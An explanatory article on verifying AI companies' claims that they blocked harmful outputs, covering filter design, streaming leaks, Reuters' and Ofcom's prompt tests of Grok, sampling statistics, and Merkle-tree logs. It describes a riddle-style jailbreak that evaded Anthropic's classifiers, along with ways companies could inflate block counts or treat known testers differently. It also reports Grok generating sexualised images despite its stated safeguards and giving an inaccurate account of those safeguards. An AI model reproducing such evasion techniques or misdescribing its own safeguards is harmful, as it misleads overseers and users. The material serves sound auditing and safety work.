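# How outsiders could verify that an AI company blocked the harmful outputs it says it blocked

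## What a company claims when it says an output was blocked

Companies that offer AI chatbots and image generators to the public try to stop their systems from delivering certain outputs, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, working malware or fake photographs of politicians. They train the models to refuse such requests, and many also run filters, which are separate programs that read the user's prompt or the model's reply and can stop the exchange. A block is any step, by the model or a filter, that keeps a requested output from reaching the user. Some companies publish figures about their blocks, but outsiders can rarely check them because the evidence is on the company's servers and nobody outside receives an output that was successfully blocked.

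Kamimura (2026) describes the difficulty as "the event vanishes" in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft cites the chatbot Grok, which produced millions of harmful images in January 2026 while its provider maintained that moderation was working. As partial remedies, regulators, auditors and researchers can send test prompts, ask for logs that reveal tampering, rely on hardware that certifies which program ran, request cryptographic proofs, or draw random samples from the company's records. These methods support different parts of a blocking claim, so it helps to separate those parts before judging the methods.

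The example throughout is an invented chat service that receives 10,000,000 requests in one month. Its operator reports that it answered 9,780,000 of them, blocked 200,000 (2%) and failed to complete 20,000 because of errors. These three figures add up to the total, which is all that someone with only the operator's report can check.

### From prompt to delivery

A request to such a service typically passes through a prompt filter, the model, and then an output filter before the output reaches the user's screen or software.

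The prompt filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. If it blocks a request, the main model never runs, so no harmful output exists, and the company has at most the prompt, the filter's score and the decision. When the model itself refuses, its reply is the refusal. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation for developers who use its Claude models, lists such refusals as "standard text responses", whereas a block by a classifier carries a special code and a failed input check returns an error. A program that tallies these codes will therefore count a model's refusal as an answered request, so the example service's 200,000 blocks may or may not include refusals, depending on whether a person or another classifier read the replies.

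Only an output filter leaves a withheld output, which is content that the model produced and the filter kept from the user. The company therefore has, at least briefly, the text or image it says it blocked.

The user's screen does not reliably show which of these happened. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found that a blocked prompt in DeepSeek's chatbot looked the same as a blocked output or a refusal by the model. They had to decrypt the traffic between browser and server to tell the three apart.

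Anthropic has described one output filter in some detail. The first version, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), checked the prompt with one classifier and the reply with another, which did not see the prompt. Attackers exploited this separation by phrasing a request for the synthesis of hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". The model answered in the same imagery, so the reply looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a system that judges each reply together with its prompt. An auditor faces the same difficulty, because a withheld output stored without its prompt may not be enough to show that it was harmful.

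The newer system, which guarded the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in two steps. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model calculates anyway on the way to each next word. The probe is therefore almost free, and it watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned smaller Claude model, and the system combines the two scores:

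final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. "The filter ran" could therefore mean that both the probe and the classifier ran or, as with roughly 94.5% of traffic, that only the probe did.

A request can also be blocked and still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can arrange for a second model to take over when a classifier blocks the first. The response then records both the block and the model that replied. Counting attempts would give one block and one answer, but counting requests would give only the answer. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model, and those turns show no block. In batch processing, where a developer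 submits many requests together, a blocked request comes back with the status "succeeded".

Some safeguards alter the output instead of stopping it. OpenAI said in an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would turn images depicting election interference into cartoons, as Pearl (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*. The user receives an image, but not the photorealistic one requested. This outcome doesn't fit any of the example service's three categories well, and a company could defend counting it as "answered" or "blocked".

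### Replies that stop halfway

Most chat services stream their replies, sending the text in pieces while the model is still generating it. The service must then either hold text back until an output filter has checked it, which slows the reply, or release text while the check continues.

Anthropic tells developers that a classifier's refusal can arrive "mid-stream after partial output" and that they should discard that output. By then the partial output has already reached the developer's software, and Anthropic bills for it. If the developer has set up a second model and isn't using streaming, the response omits the partial text, but the usage record still shows how many tokens (word fragments) the first model generated. That count, which Anthropic supplies, is one of the few traces of a withheld output that outsiders receive.

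For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter that checks text as the user receives it. The company guarantees a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is some 170 words of English, enough for a short list of ingredients and steps.

Even a filter that checks a reply as the model writes it lags a little. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop a harmless reply. As a result, harmful text has to build up before the score rises. In one of their tests on recorded attacks, they counted the defence as a success if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point during the reply, however much the model had already written. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

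Some chatbots have shown users text and then removed it. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described how DeepSeek's chatbot, asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, began to type an account of the massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. Two months later, Ablove and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, asking each question five times in each language. They recorded both what the servers sent and what the browser displayed. All five services sent part or all of the answer to the user's machine before an output block took effect. For DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, the cut-off answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu's service sent the full answer but displayed only a fragment. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent two sentences naming Xi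 Jinping, but the screen showed a content security warning.

These filters enforced political censorship, and the services have since changed their models, but the same sequence of events can occur with any filter that acts after delivery has begun. A company that logged those exchanges as "blocked" would be right about the screen but wrong about what it had sent over the network. Release therefore has to mean delivery of all or part of an output to anyone outside the company's filtered system, by any route, whether or not a person read it.

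### Five statements in one claim

The sentence "we blocked this harmful output" contains five statements, each of which can be false while the other four are true.

| Statement | A false claim that matches it |
|---|---|
| The request was genuine. | The company's own staff or scripts sent the prompt, and the company counts it as misuse that it stopped. |
| The model produced a harmful output. | The model refused at once, or the withheld text was harmless. |
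| The filter ran and ordered a block. | The filter was off, or only observed, and someone entered "blocked" in the record for another reason. |
| No part of the output was released. | The user received the first paragraphs, or the whole output left by another route. |
| The records are complete. | The company left out the requests whose harmful outputs got through. |

A company can easily inflate its count with its own prompts. If testers employed by the example service sent 150,000 forbidden prompts during the month and the filter blocked them all, three quarters of the service's 200,000 blocks would be real but come from its own testers. Honest testing can produce this much traffic. The people Anthropic recruited to attack its newer filter made about 198,000 attempts. Such test traffic is useful, and it misleads only when a company reports it as blocked misuse by the public.

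The claim that there was a harmful output can be wrong in less obvious ways. If a prompt filter or the model's own refusal ends the exchange, no such output existed, and the company can claim only that it declined a request. Some blocks also have little to do with harm. Anthropic acknowledges that benign work can set off its classifiers for cyberattacks and biology. Another classifier category covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. A total that combines all of these measures how often the classifiers intervened, but someone has to examine the withheld material to determine how often they prevented harm.

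A company could also inflate its figures by counting errors as blocks. If the example service relabelled its 20,000 failed requests this way, its count of blocks would rise by a tenth, from 200,000 to 220,000, and the categories would still add up to the same total.

An output can also reach people by a route the filter does not cover. The same company may offer the model through a second product, through an API with weaker settings, or to a business partner who runs it without the filter. An employee may copy a withheld output from the archive. In each case, the record of the original block is still accurate, but the claim that nobody received the output is false.

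Leaving outputs out of the records is the simplest deception and the hardest to detect from the records alone. If the example service delivered 30,000 harmful images through a server that it never logged, its report would still show 10,000,000 requests, correctly divided. Kamimura concedes that the draft's own logging scheme makes logged refusals auditable but cannot prove that nothing was generated without being logged.

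### Two published figures

In a blog update on 8 November 2024, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US election (Euronews, 2024). Euronews presented these as attempts to make deepfakes, but OpenAI's safeguard refused requests for images of real people in general, so a request for a birthday card with Biden's face on it would also have counted. One person who rephrased a request ten times could have added ten to the total. Nobody outside the company had the records needed to reproduce the estimate.

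The count also omits the requests that succeeded, which matter more to a voter. Outsiders can learn something about those by submitting similar requests themselves. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran their spring tests on six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company. Such tests sample what a system will do for a tester, but no number of them could confirm or refute the count of 250,000.

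Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% is more precise and covers a stated period, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It too rests on traffic that only the company can see, and Cunningham and colleagues do not give the total number of requests. They define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, but they measured it in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a new system processes live traffic while its decisions have no effect. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the flagged exchanges were actually stopped.

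At that rate the example service would have 5,000 flags a month instead of 200,000 blocks. The gap would be almost no evidence of which service is safer, since Anthropic's filter looks only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons material and the example service counts blocks of every kind. Even for a single filter, a falling rate could reflect fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. The earlier version of Anthropic's filter had flagged 0.38% of traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that the drop reflects fewer false alarms. Their evidence is separate from the flag rate and comes from about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, which turned up one serious vulnerability.

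### Why non-release is harder to prove than release

One captured copy is enough to prove that an output left the company's server. Ablove and colleagues captured the text as it arrived at a computer they controlled and compared it with what the screen showed. Anyone who looks at the captured traffic can see that the server had sent the supposedly blocked answer.

To prove that an output was not released, a company has to rule out release by any route at any time. It would need to show that the text did not go out in the stream, in a retry, through another product, to a contractor or in a backup, and that nobody will take it from the archive next year. Copying a digital file leaves the original unchanged, so examining a withheld output cannot reveal whether a second copy exists. If the researchers' interception had found nothing, it would have shown only that there was no release on their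 own connections during one week in March 2025.

A model can also produce the same content again after a block. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a question triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 in which it did so in all five runs. A user whose answer is blocked may therefore get a different result by asking again. If the second answer is worded differently, a search for exact copies of the withheld text will miss it.

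A company can realistically prove a narrower claim, that a particular server sent out only the replies listed in a particular record during a particular period. Special hardware can support this claim. One example is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that protects the running program even from the machine's owner. The claim covers only that server, so the company would need separate evidence for other routes a reply could take.

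### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical proposals for checking blocking claims rely on three cryptographic tools, all of them in everyday use elsewhere.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3. Any change in the input gives an unrelated hash, so an auditor who holds a file's hash can later detect whether the company has altered the file, without having kept a copy. There is also no practical way to compute the input from the hash. Kamimura's draft uses this property to keep prompts private by logging the SHA-256 hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself.

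A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and the hash of the message to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Suppose the example service sends a user the signed message "request 4417: blocked". If the company's records later list request 4417 as answered, the user can show the contradiction to a regulator, and the company cannot plausibly deny having written the message. The signature does not show whether the message was true when the company signed it.

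A commitment lets a company fix a record now and reveal it later. A plain hash would not do, because the content of many records is easy to guess. Request 4417 ended in an answer, a block or an error, so anyone who knows the format can hash all three possibilities and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random number *r* and publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*r*, "request 4417: blocked")

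An outsider who has the published value *c* but not *r* has no practical way to learn the outcome. When an auditor asks about the request months later, the company hands over *r* and the record, and the auditor repeats the calculation. If the result equals *c*, the record is the one the company fixed at the start. To cheat, the company would have to find two random numbers in advance, one that yields *c* with "blocked" and another that yields the same *c* with "answered". For SHA-256 that takes on the order of 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. With a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single value at the top, the company can fix all 10,000,000 records by publishing one value.

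A commitment protects a record only from changes made after the commitment is published. If a company delivers an output, records it as "blocked", and commits to that entry a second later, the false record is as well protected as a true one would be. But the company can no longer adjust its records after learning which of them an auditor wants to see. Kamimura states that a recorded refusal establishes that the company claimed a refusal, and when, but not that the refusal was correct.

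## Testing the system with prompts from outside

The simplest check on a blocking claim requires no cooperation from the company. A tester opens an ordinary account, sends prompts that the company says it blocks, and counts how often the forbidden output comes back. The tester should decide beforehand what will count as a failure and how many prompts to send, because it is tempting to stop when the results look good. The tester should save the network traffic as well as what appears on screen.

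Such tests can take very little effort. In January 2026, nine reporters cast serious doubt on the new safeguards that the social network X had announced for the chatbot Grok, using only 98 prompts.

### What X said it had restricted

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns X. Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter posted photos. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

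On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. On 14 January, its safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The German broadcaster DW reported that the measures applied to all users, including paying ones. X also promised further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, but did not name them.

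This claim covers only Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app or website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. On X, Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A tester who gets a bikini picture from the website therefore shows that Grok still makes such pictures, but does not contradict what X said about the account.

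### The Reuters test

Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February. Six men and three women in the US and the UK had given Grok photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results of both rounds. The last column of the table below adds the margin of error.

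| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 81.8% | 69.7% to 89.8% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67.4% | 52.5% to 79.5% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. When they gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined every time.

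The intervals allow for luck. If Grok's true rate of compliance was 75%, one batch of 55 prompts might produce 38 images and the next 45. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The one used here, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96. For the first batch it gives 79.7% plus or minus 10.1 points, and for the second 66.0% plus or minus 13.5.

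The share of successful requests fell by 14.4 points between the batches. The two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, since overlapping intervals can conceal a real difference. Calculating an interval for the fall itself is more informative:

14.4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.818 × 0.182/55 + 0.674 × 0.326/43) = 14.4 ± 17.3 points

The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. If nothing had changed at xAI, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

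These calculations also treat each prompt as a separate trial, which understates the uncertainty when prompts build on one another. One reporter in London asked Grok for a bikini picture of a shy male colleague, then said that the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose, and later said that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept producing images. A series of related requests like this provides less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

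Even if the rate had clearly fallen, the test would not have shown why. Reuters ran the second batch five days after first asking for comment, so the company knew by then that reporters were investigating. X and xAI did not respond when Reuters asked what they had changed between the batches, and Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a new model, a new policy or randomness.

The test is much better evidence that Grok was still failing. Even at the lower end of the second interval, Grok complied with more than half of these requests. It is less clear whether X's statement was false. Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same volume of images, which is roughly what X had promised, but the chatbot still complied when reporters prompted it.

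A single prompt would have given a very different impression. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Euronews Next asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, between the two batches, and got none. Grok replied that xAI had put content blocks in place and that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images". A chatbot generates descriptions of its safeguards as it does any other text, so this reply doesn't verify that the blocks worked. The day before, the European nonprofit AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

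### Ofcom's accounts

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has also tested Grok directly, as part of an investigation of X that it opened on 12 January. Ofcom announced this "behavioural audit" on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator updates as it plans new research, describes a plan for its researchers to observe X, and Grok on X, during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom manages. The plan did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

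Ofcom has published no results for Grok from this work. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that in certain circumstances, accounts whose owners had not proved their age could still open pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but does not say whether its test accounts or the documents it demanded from X revealed the problem.

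Ofcom has since extended its testing to other chatbots, and named ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie in its *Transparency notice* (2026), published on 22 June. Researchers set up accounts for fictional users, some aged 13 to 17 and some adult, and record the replies under a fixed protocol. Sending the same prompt from a child's account and an adult's can reveal whether a safeguard for children has any effect, even if the researchers don't know how it works. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and to publish shortly afterwards.

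It also planned to test AI models and search engines through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, with queries that might produce content harmful to children. The tests were meant to inform Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which came out in October. Results from an API may not apply to the chatbot that children use, because the same model can have different filters in each.

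### Counting the images that got through

Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could also study what it had released to real users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the extrapolation, which multiplies the share in the sample by the estimated total:

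12,995/20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the same multiplication turns into about 23,000.

Because the sample is so large, the first figure has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so the true number could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume that every image was classified correctly.

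The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it included men and children. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They counted only images of women and conservatively estimated 41%, or 1.8 million images. The gap between that and CCDH's 65% is more than thirty times CCDH's sampling error.

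Extrapolating to all of a system's outputs requires a random sample and a known total. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. Bouchaud described the collection as not exhaustive and did not estimate a total for all Grok images.

These studies measured what Grok actually released, which test prompts can only suggest. They could not show how many requests Grok refused over the same days, so they give no failure rate. All three cover a period before the restrictions of 14 January. Nobody could repeat them for a chatbot that replies in private, as most do.

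### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester sends 300 forbidden prompts and the service blocks them all. The service may still let some through in ordinary use, since one that fails to block one in 1,000 such prompts will usually pass this test.

The most that the failure rate could plausibly be follows from a short calculation. If each prompt has the same chance *p* of getting through, the chance that *n* independent prompts all fail to get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

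(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 tests produce no failures, the tester can use what statisticians call the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% can still allow a lot of harm. If the public sends the example service 200,000 requests a month that it should block, a 1% failure rate means 2,000 releases. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit drops to 200 releases. The tester would need 600,000 clean tests to bring it down to one release a month, which is three times the number of real requests.

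The rule holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. It also requires independent trials, a system that stays the same throughout and treats the tester like anyone else, and a tester who notices every failure.

The tests can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the service treats every repetition alike, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%. Sending many prompts in one conversation causes a similar problem, because a block may divert later prompts to a fallback model instead of the model being tested.

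Hand-picked prompts break the first assumption because they are not a sample of any larger set of prompts. Testers can get a clean result by using blunt requests that any filter would catch, or a bad one by using clever requests. When CCDH tested ChatGPT accounts set up for teenagers, the share of harmful responses rose to 82% once the researchers disguised their risky prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). That figure is informative about how well the safeguards withstand disguise, but it isn't the rate at which ordinary teenagers receive harmful answers. Reuters' 82% is likewise a rate for its reporters' prompts.

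Hand-picked prompts are still useful for finding failures, and anyone doing that should choose the prompts most likely to cause them. But the failure rate on those prompts is not a good estimate of the rate for all users.

Testers could have drawn a random sample of real requests to Grok, because people made them in public. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and at least a quarter of them asked for an image. A tester could draw requests at random from such a collection and resend them with photos of consenting adults, as Reuters did. The rule of three would then apply to public requests on X in that week. Only the company has the real requests to a private chatbot, so a random sample of those has to come from its records.

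### Why tests cannot confirm a count of blocks

A single forbidden output refutes a claim that a service blocks everything of that kind. Testing cannot confirm a count of past blocks, such as OpenAI's 250,000 rejected image requests, because that number depends on how often other people asked. A tester can at most measure the share of requests that the service blocks during the test. The result does not show how the service performed earlier, because the company may have since repaired a filter that let everything through.

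Testers may not know how many of their own prompts the service blocked. Across the two Reuters batches, Grok failed to deliver the requested image for 24 of 98 requests. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it gave no answer, displayed a generic error or produced pictures of different, apparently invented people. Grok therefore blocked between seven and 24 requests, depending on how many of these other failures were deliberate. The reporters also could not tell whether xAI's system had generated the picture and then withheld it.

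A test therefore mainly checks one of the five statements in a blocking claim, the one about release, and only for the tester's own account. Testers could learn more if they could look up their own prompts in the company's log and check the entries.

### When the company recognises the tester

A company that knows which accounts belong to testers can filter them more strictly than other accounts. It might recognise them by an email address, a payment card, a network address or a run of prompts copied from a published test. It can also tighten the filter for all users during a test and relax it afterwards. Ofcom told X in February which months to expect researchers, and Reuters requested comment before its second batch of prompts. There is no evidence that X took advantage of either, but outside tests alone could not rule it out.

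A company may treat testers differently from other users without meaning to mislead them. For example, its service may put stricter limits on any account that repeatedly asks for forbidden material, as testers do. Their results would then overstate how well the filter blocks requests from someone asking for the first time.

To avoid special treatment, testers can use accounts that the company cannot identify as theirs. Since summer 2026, Ofcom has allowed its researchers, where necessary, to use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" when they check whether platforms meet their duties on illegal content. Testers can also spread prompts over many people's ordinary accounts and over random dates. A better test is to send the same prompts from known and unknown accounts and compare the results. If 100 prompts produced two forbidden images on the known account and 20 on the unknown one, a difference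 that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This comparison can expose special treatment of known accounts, but it would miss a filter that the company had temporarily tightened for everyone.

Undisclosed testing has its own legal risks. Most companies' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful outputs, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that breaking such a policy also breaks the terms of service. A company can then close the tester's account or take legal action. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes that X blocked the group's work on non-consensual sexual images. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over data it had collected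 from X. A court dismissed the case, and Conger and colleagues noted in January 2026 that an appeal was pending.

### Prompts that testers may not send

The normal test is close to impossible for images of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such an image is a serious crime, and the usual exceptions do not cover a reporter testing a filter. A filter failure is the result that would matter most to the public, but it would leave the tester with an illegal image and at risk of prosecution.

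Reuters stayed well away from this line. Its reporters used photos of adults who had agreed to take part, and did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Outsiders learned about Grok's images of children from people who examined pictures that were already public. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women and girls in minimal attire, some of them very young, and documented the worst outputs without publishing them.

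The UK has moved to make authorised testing possible. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when they tested for these risks. The government proposed a "technology testing defence" covering child abuse images, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, which a Home Office minister had set out two weeks earlier in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) says the authorised testers would come from the technology industry and child protection charities. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The defence does not help newspapers or independent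 researchers who lack authorisation, and a company may well know who the authorised testers are.

US federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued that fear of prosecution discourages even AI companies from testing their own models properly (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a "good-faith" safe harbour, meaning a legal exemption for prevention work.

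Without such an exemption, testers have to rely on substitutes. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, notes that teams may test lawful scenarios instead of trying to produce illegal content. For instance, they might check whether an image generator refuses to put a consenting adult in a bikini when told that the person objects. Failing this test is a bad sign, but passing it is only weak evidence that the system blocks child abuse images, because the company may use a separate filter for those that the test never triggers.

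## Logs that reveal later changes

Test prompts show how a service behaves during the test. To learn what it did last month, an outsider needs the company's records, which the company can edit. In an ordinary database, an engineer with administrator rights can change a request's status from "answered" to "blocked" and then delete the trace of the change. A regulator who later asks for the records would see nothing wrong. Backups and internal access logs add little, because the company controls them too.

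*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares digital records with a scientist's notebook. The notebook's pages are numbered and sewn in, so removing or replacing one leaves signs, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any. Depositing a copy with an outside service doesn't fully solve the problem, because the service could collude with its client. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) studies a log whose only author is an "untrusted logger", which is also the position of an AI company that records its own blocks. Crosby and Wallach accept that nobody can stop such a logger from altering or destroying files it holds, so their design aims only to make alterations detectable.

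### A chain of hashes

The simplest such design ties each entry to all the entries before it. The company computes a hash for the first entry and then includes each hash in the calculation of the next:

*C*₁ = SHA-256(entry 1)

*C*ₙ = SHA-256(*C*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If the example service later changes entry 4417, *C*₄₄₁₇ changes too, and so does every value after it. An outsider who wrote down the last value at the end of the month can therefore detect a change to any of the 10,000,000 entries.

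The company could change the entry and recompute the rest of the chain, which would take an ordinary computer less than a minute. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone else holds a copy of one of the later values. Haber and Stornetta arranged this by giving each client of a time-stamping service a signed certificate that included data from the previous client's request. Anyone who doubted a certificate could ask the next client for theirs, then the one after that. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before reaching its end.

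Checking a chain takes a lot of data. To prove that entry 4417 belongs to the chain that ends in the published value, the example service would have to supply a hash for each of the 9,995,583 later entries, about 320 megabytes in all. According to Crosby and Wallach, proving one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million takes 800 megabytes with a chain and 3 kilobytes with a tree.

### A tree of hashes

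Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that Ralph Merkle had used for another purpose in 1980. They compared it to a tournament. The entries' hashes pair off, the hash of each pair goes on to the next round, and a single value, the root, remains at the end. With eight entries, the Merkle tree looks like this, where h1 is the hash of entry 1, h12 the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on:

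```
                      root
                 /           \
         h1234                   h5678
        /     \                 /     \
    h12         h34         h56         h78
   /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
  h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
```

Suppose a tester has a copy of entry 4 and knows the published root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company supplies three hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. The tester then

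1. computes h4 from entry 4,
2. combines h3 and h4 to get h34,
3. combines h12 and h34 to get h1234,
4. combines h1234 and h5678 to get the root.

If the result equals the published root, the log contains entry 4 in that position and with that wording. This is an inclusion proof. To pass the check with an altered entry, the company would have to find different hashes that lead to the same root, which is as impractical as breaking SHA-256. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the current specification for logs of website certificates. It also puts one prefix before entries and another before pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

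Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for *n* entries contains about log₂ *n* hashes. For the example service's 10,000,000 entries, log₂ *n* is about 23.3, so a proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

The proof for entry 4 includes h3, the hash of somebody else's entry. Each entry therefore needs its own long random number, as in a commitment, so that the tester can't work out the contents of entry 3 by guessing.

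The tree can also commit the company to totals. Crosby and Wallach attach extra information to each node, such as the largest bank transaction below it, and include this information in the hashes. The example service could attach the number of blocked requests below each node. The root would then commit the company to a total of 200,000, and an auditor who checked any entry would also check the additions between that entry and the root.

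### Proving that the log has only grown

Every new entry changes the root, so the root differs each day even if the company is honest. An outsider who has kept an old root can use a consistency proof to check whether the company has only added entries since then or has also changed earlier ones.

Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. The two roots are

Monday's root = SHA-256(h1234, h56)

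Tuesday's root = SHA-256(h1234, SHA-256(h56, h78))

The company supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the outsider checks both equations. Because the same h1234 and h56 appear in both, the first six entries are the same on both days. If the company had changed entry 4 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 would satisfy both equations. The outsider doesn't have to read any entries. A consistency proof for 10,000,000 entries needs at most 25 hashes, according to the formula that Laurie and colleagues give.

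### Publishing the roots

These proofs work only if someone outside the company also has the old roots. Otherwise, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without anyone detecting it. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a root in newspaper advertisements every day, because libraries in many places would keep copies.

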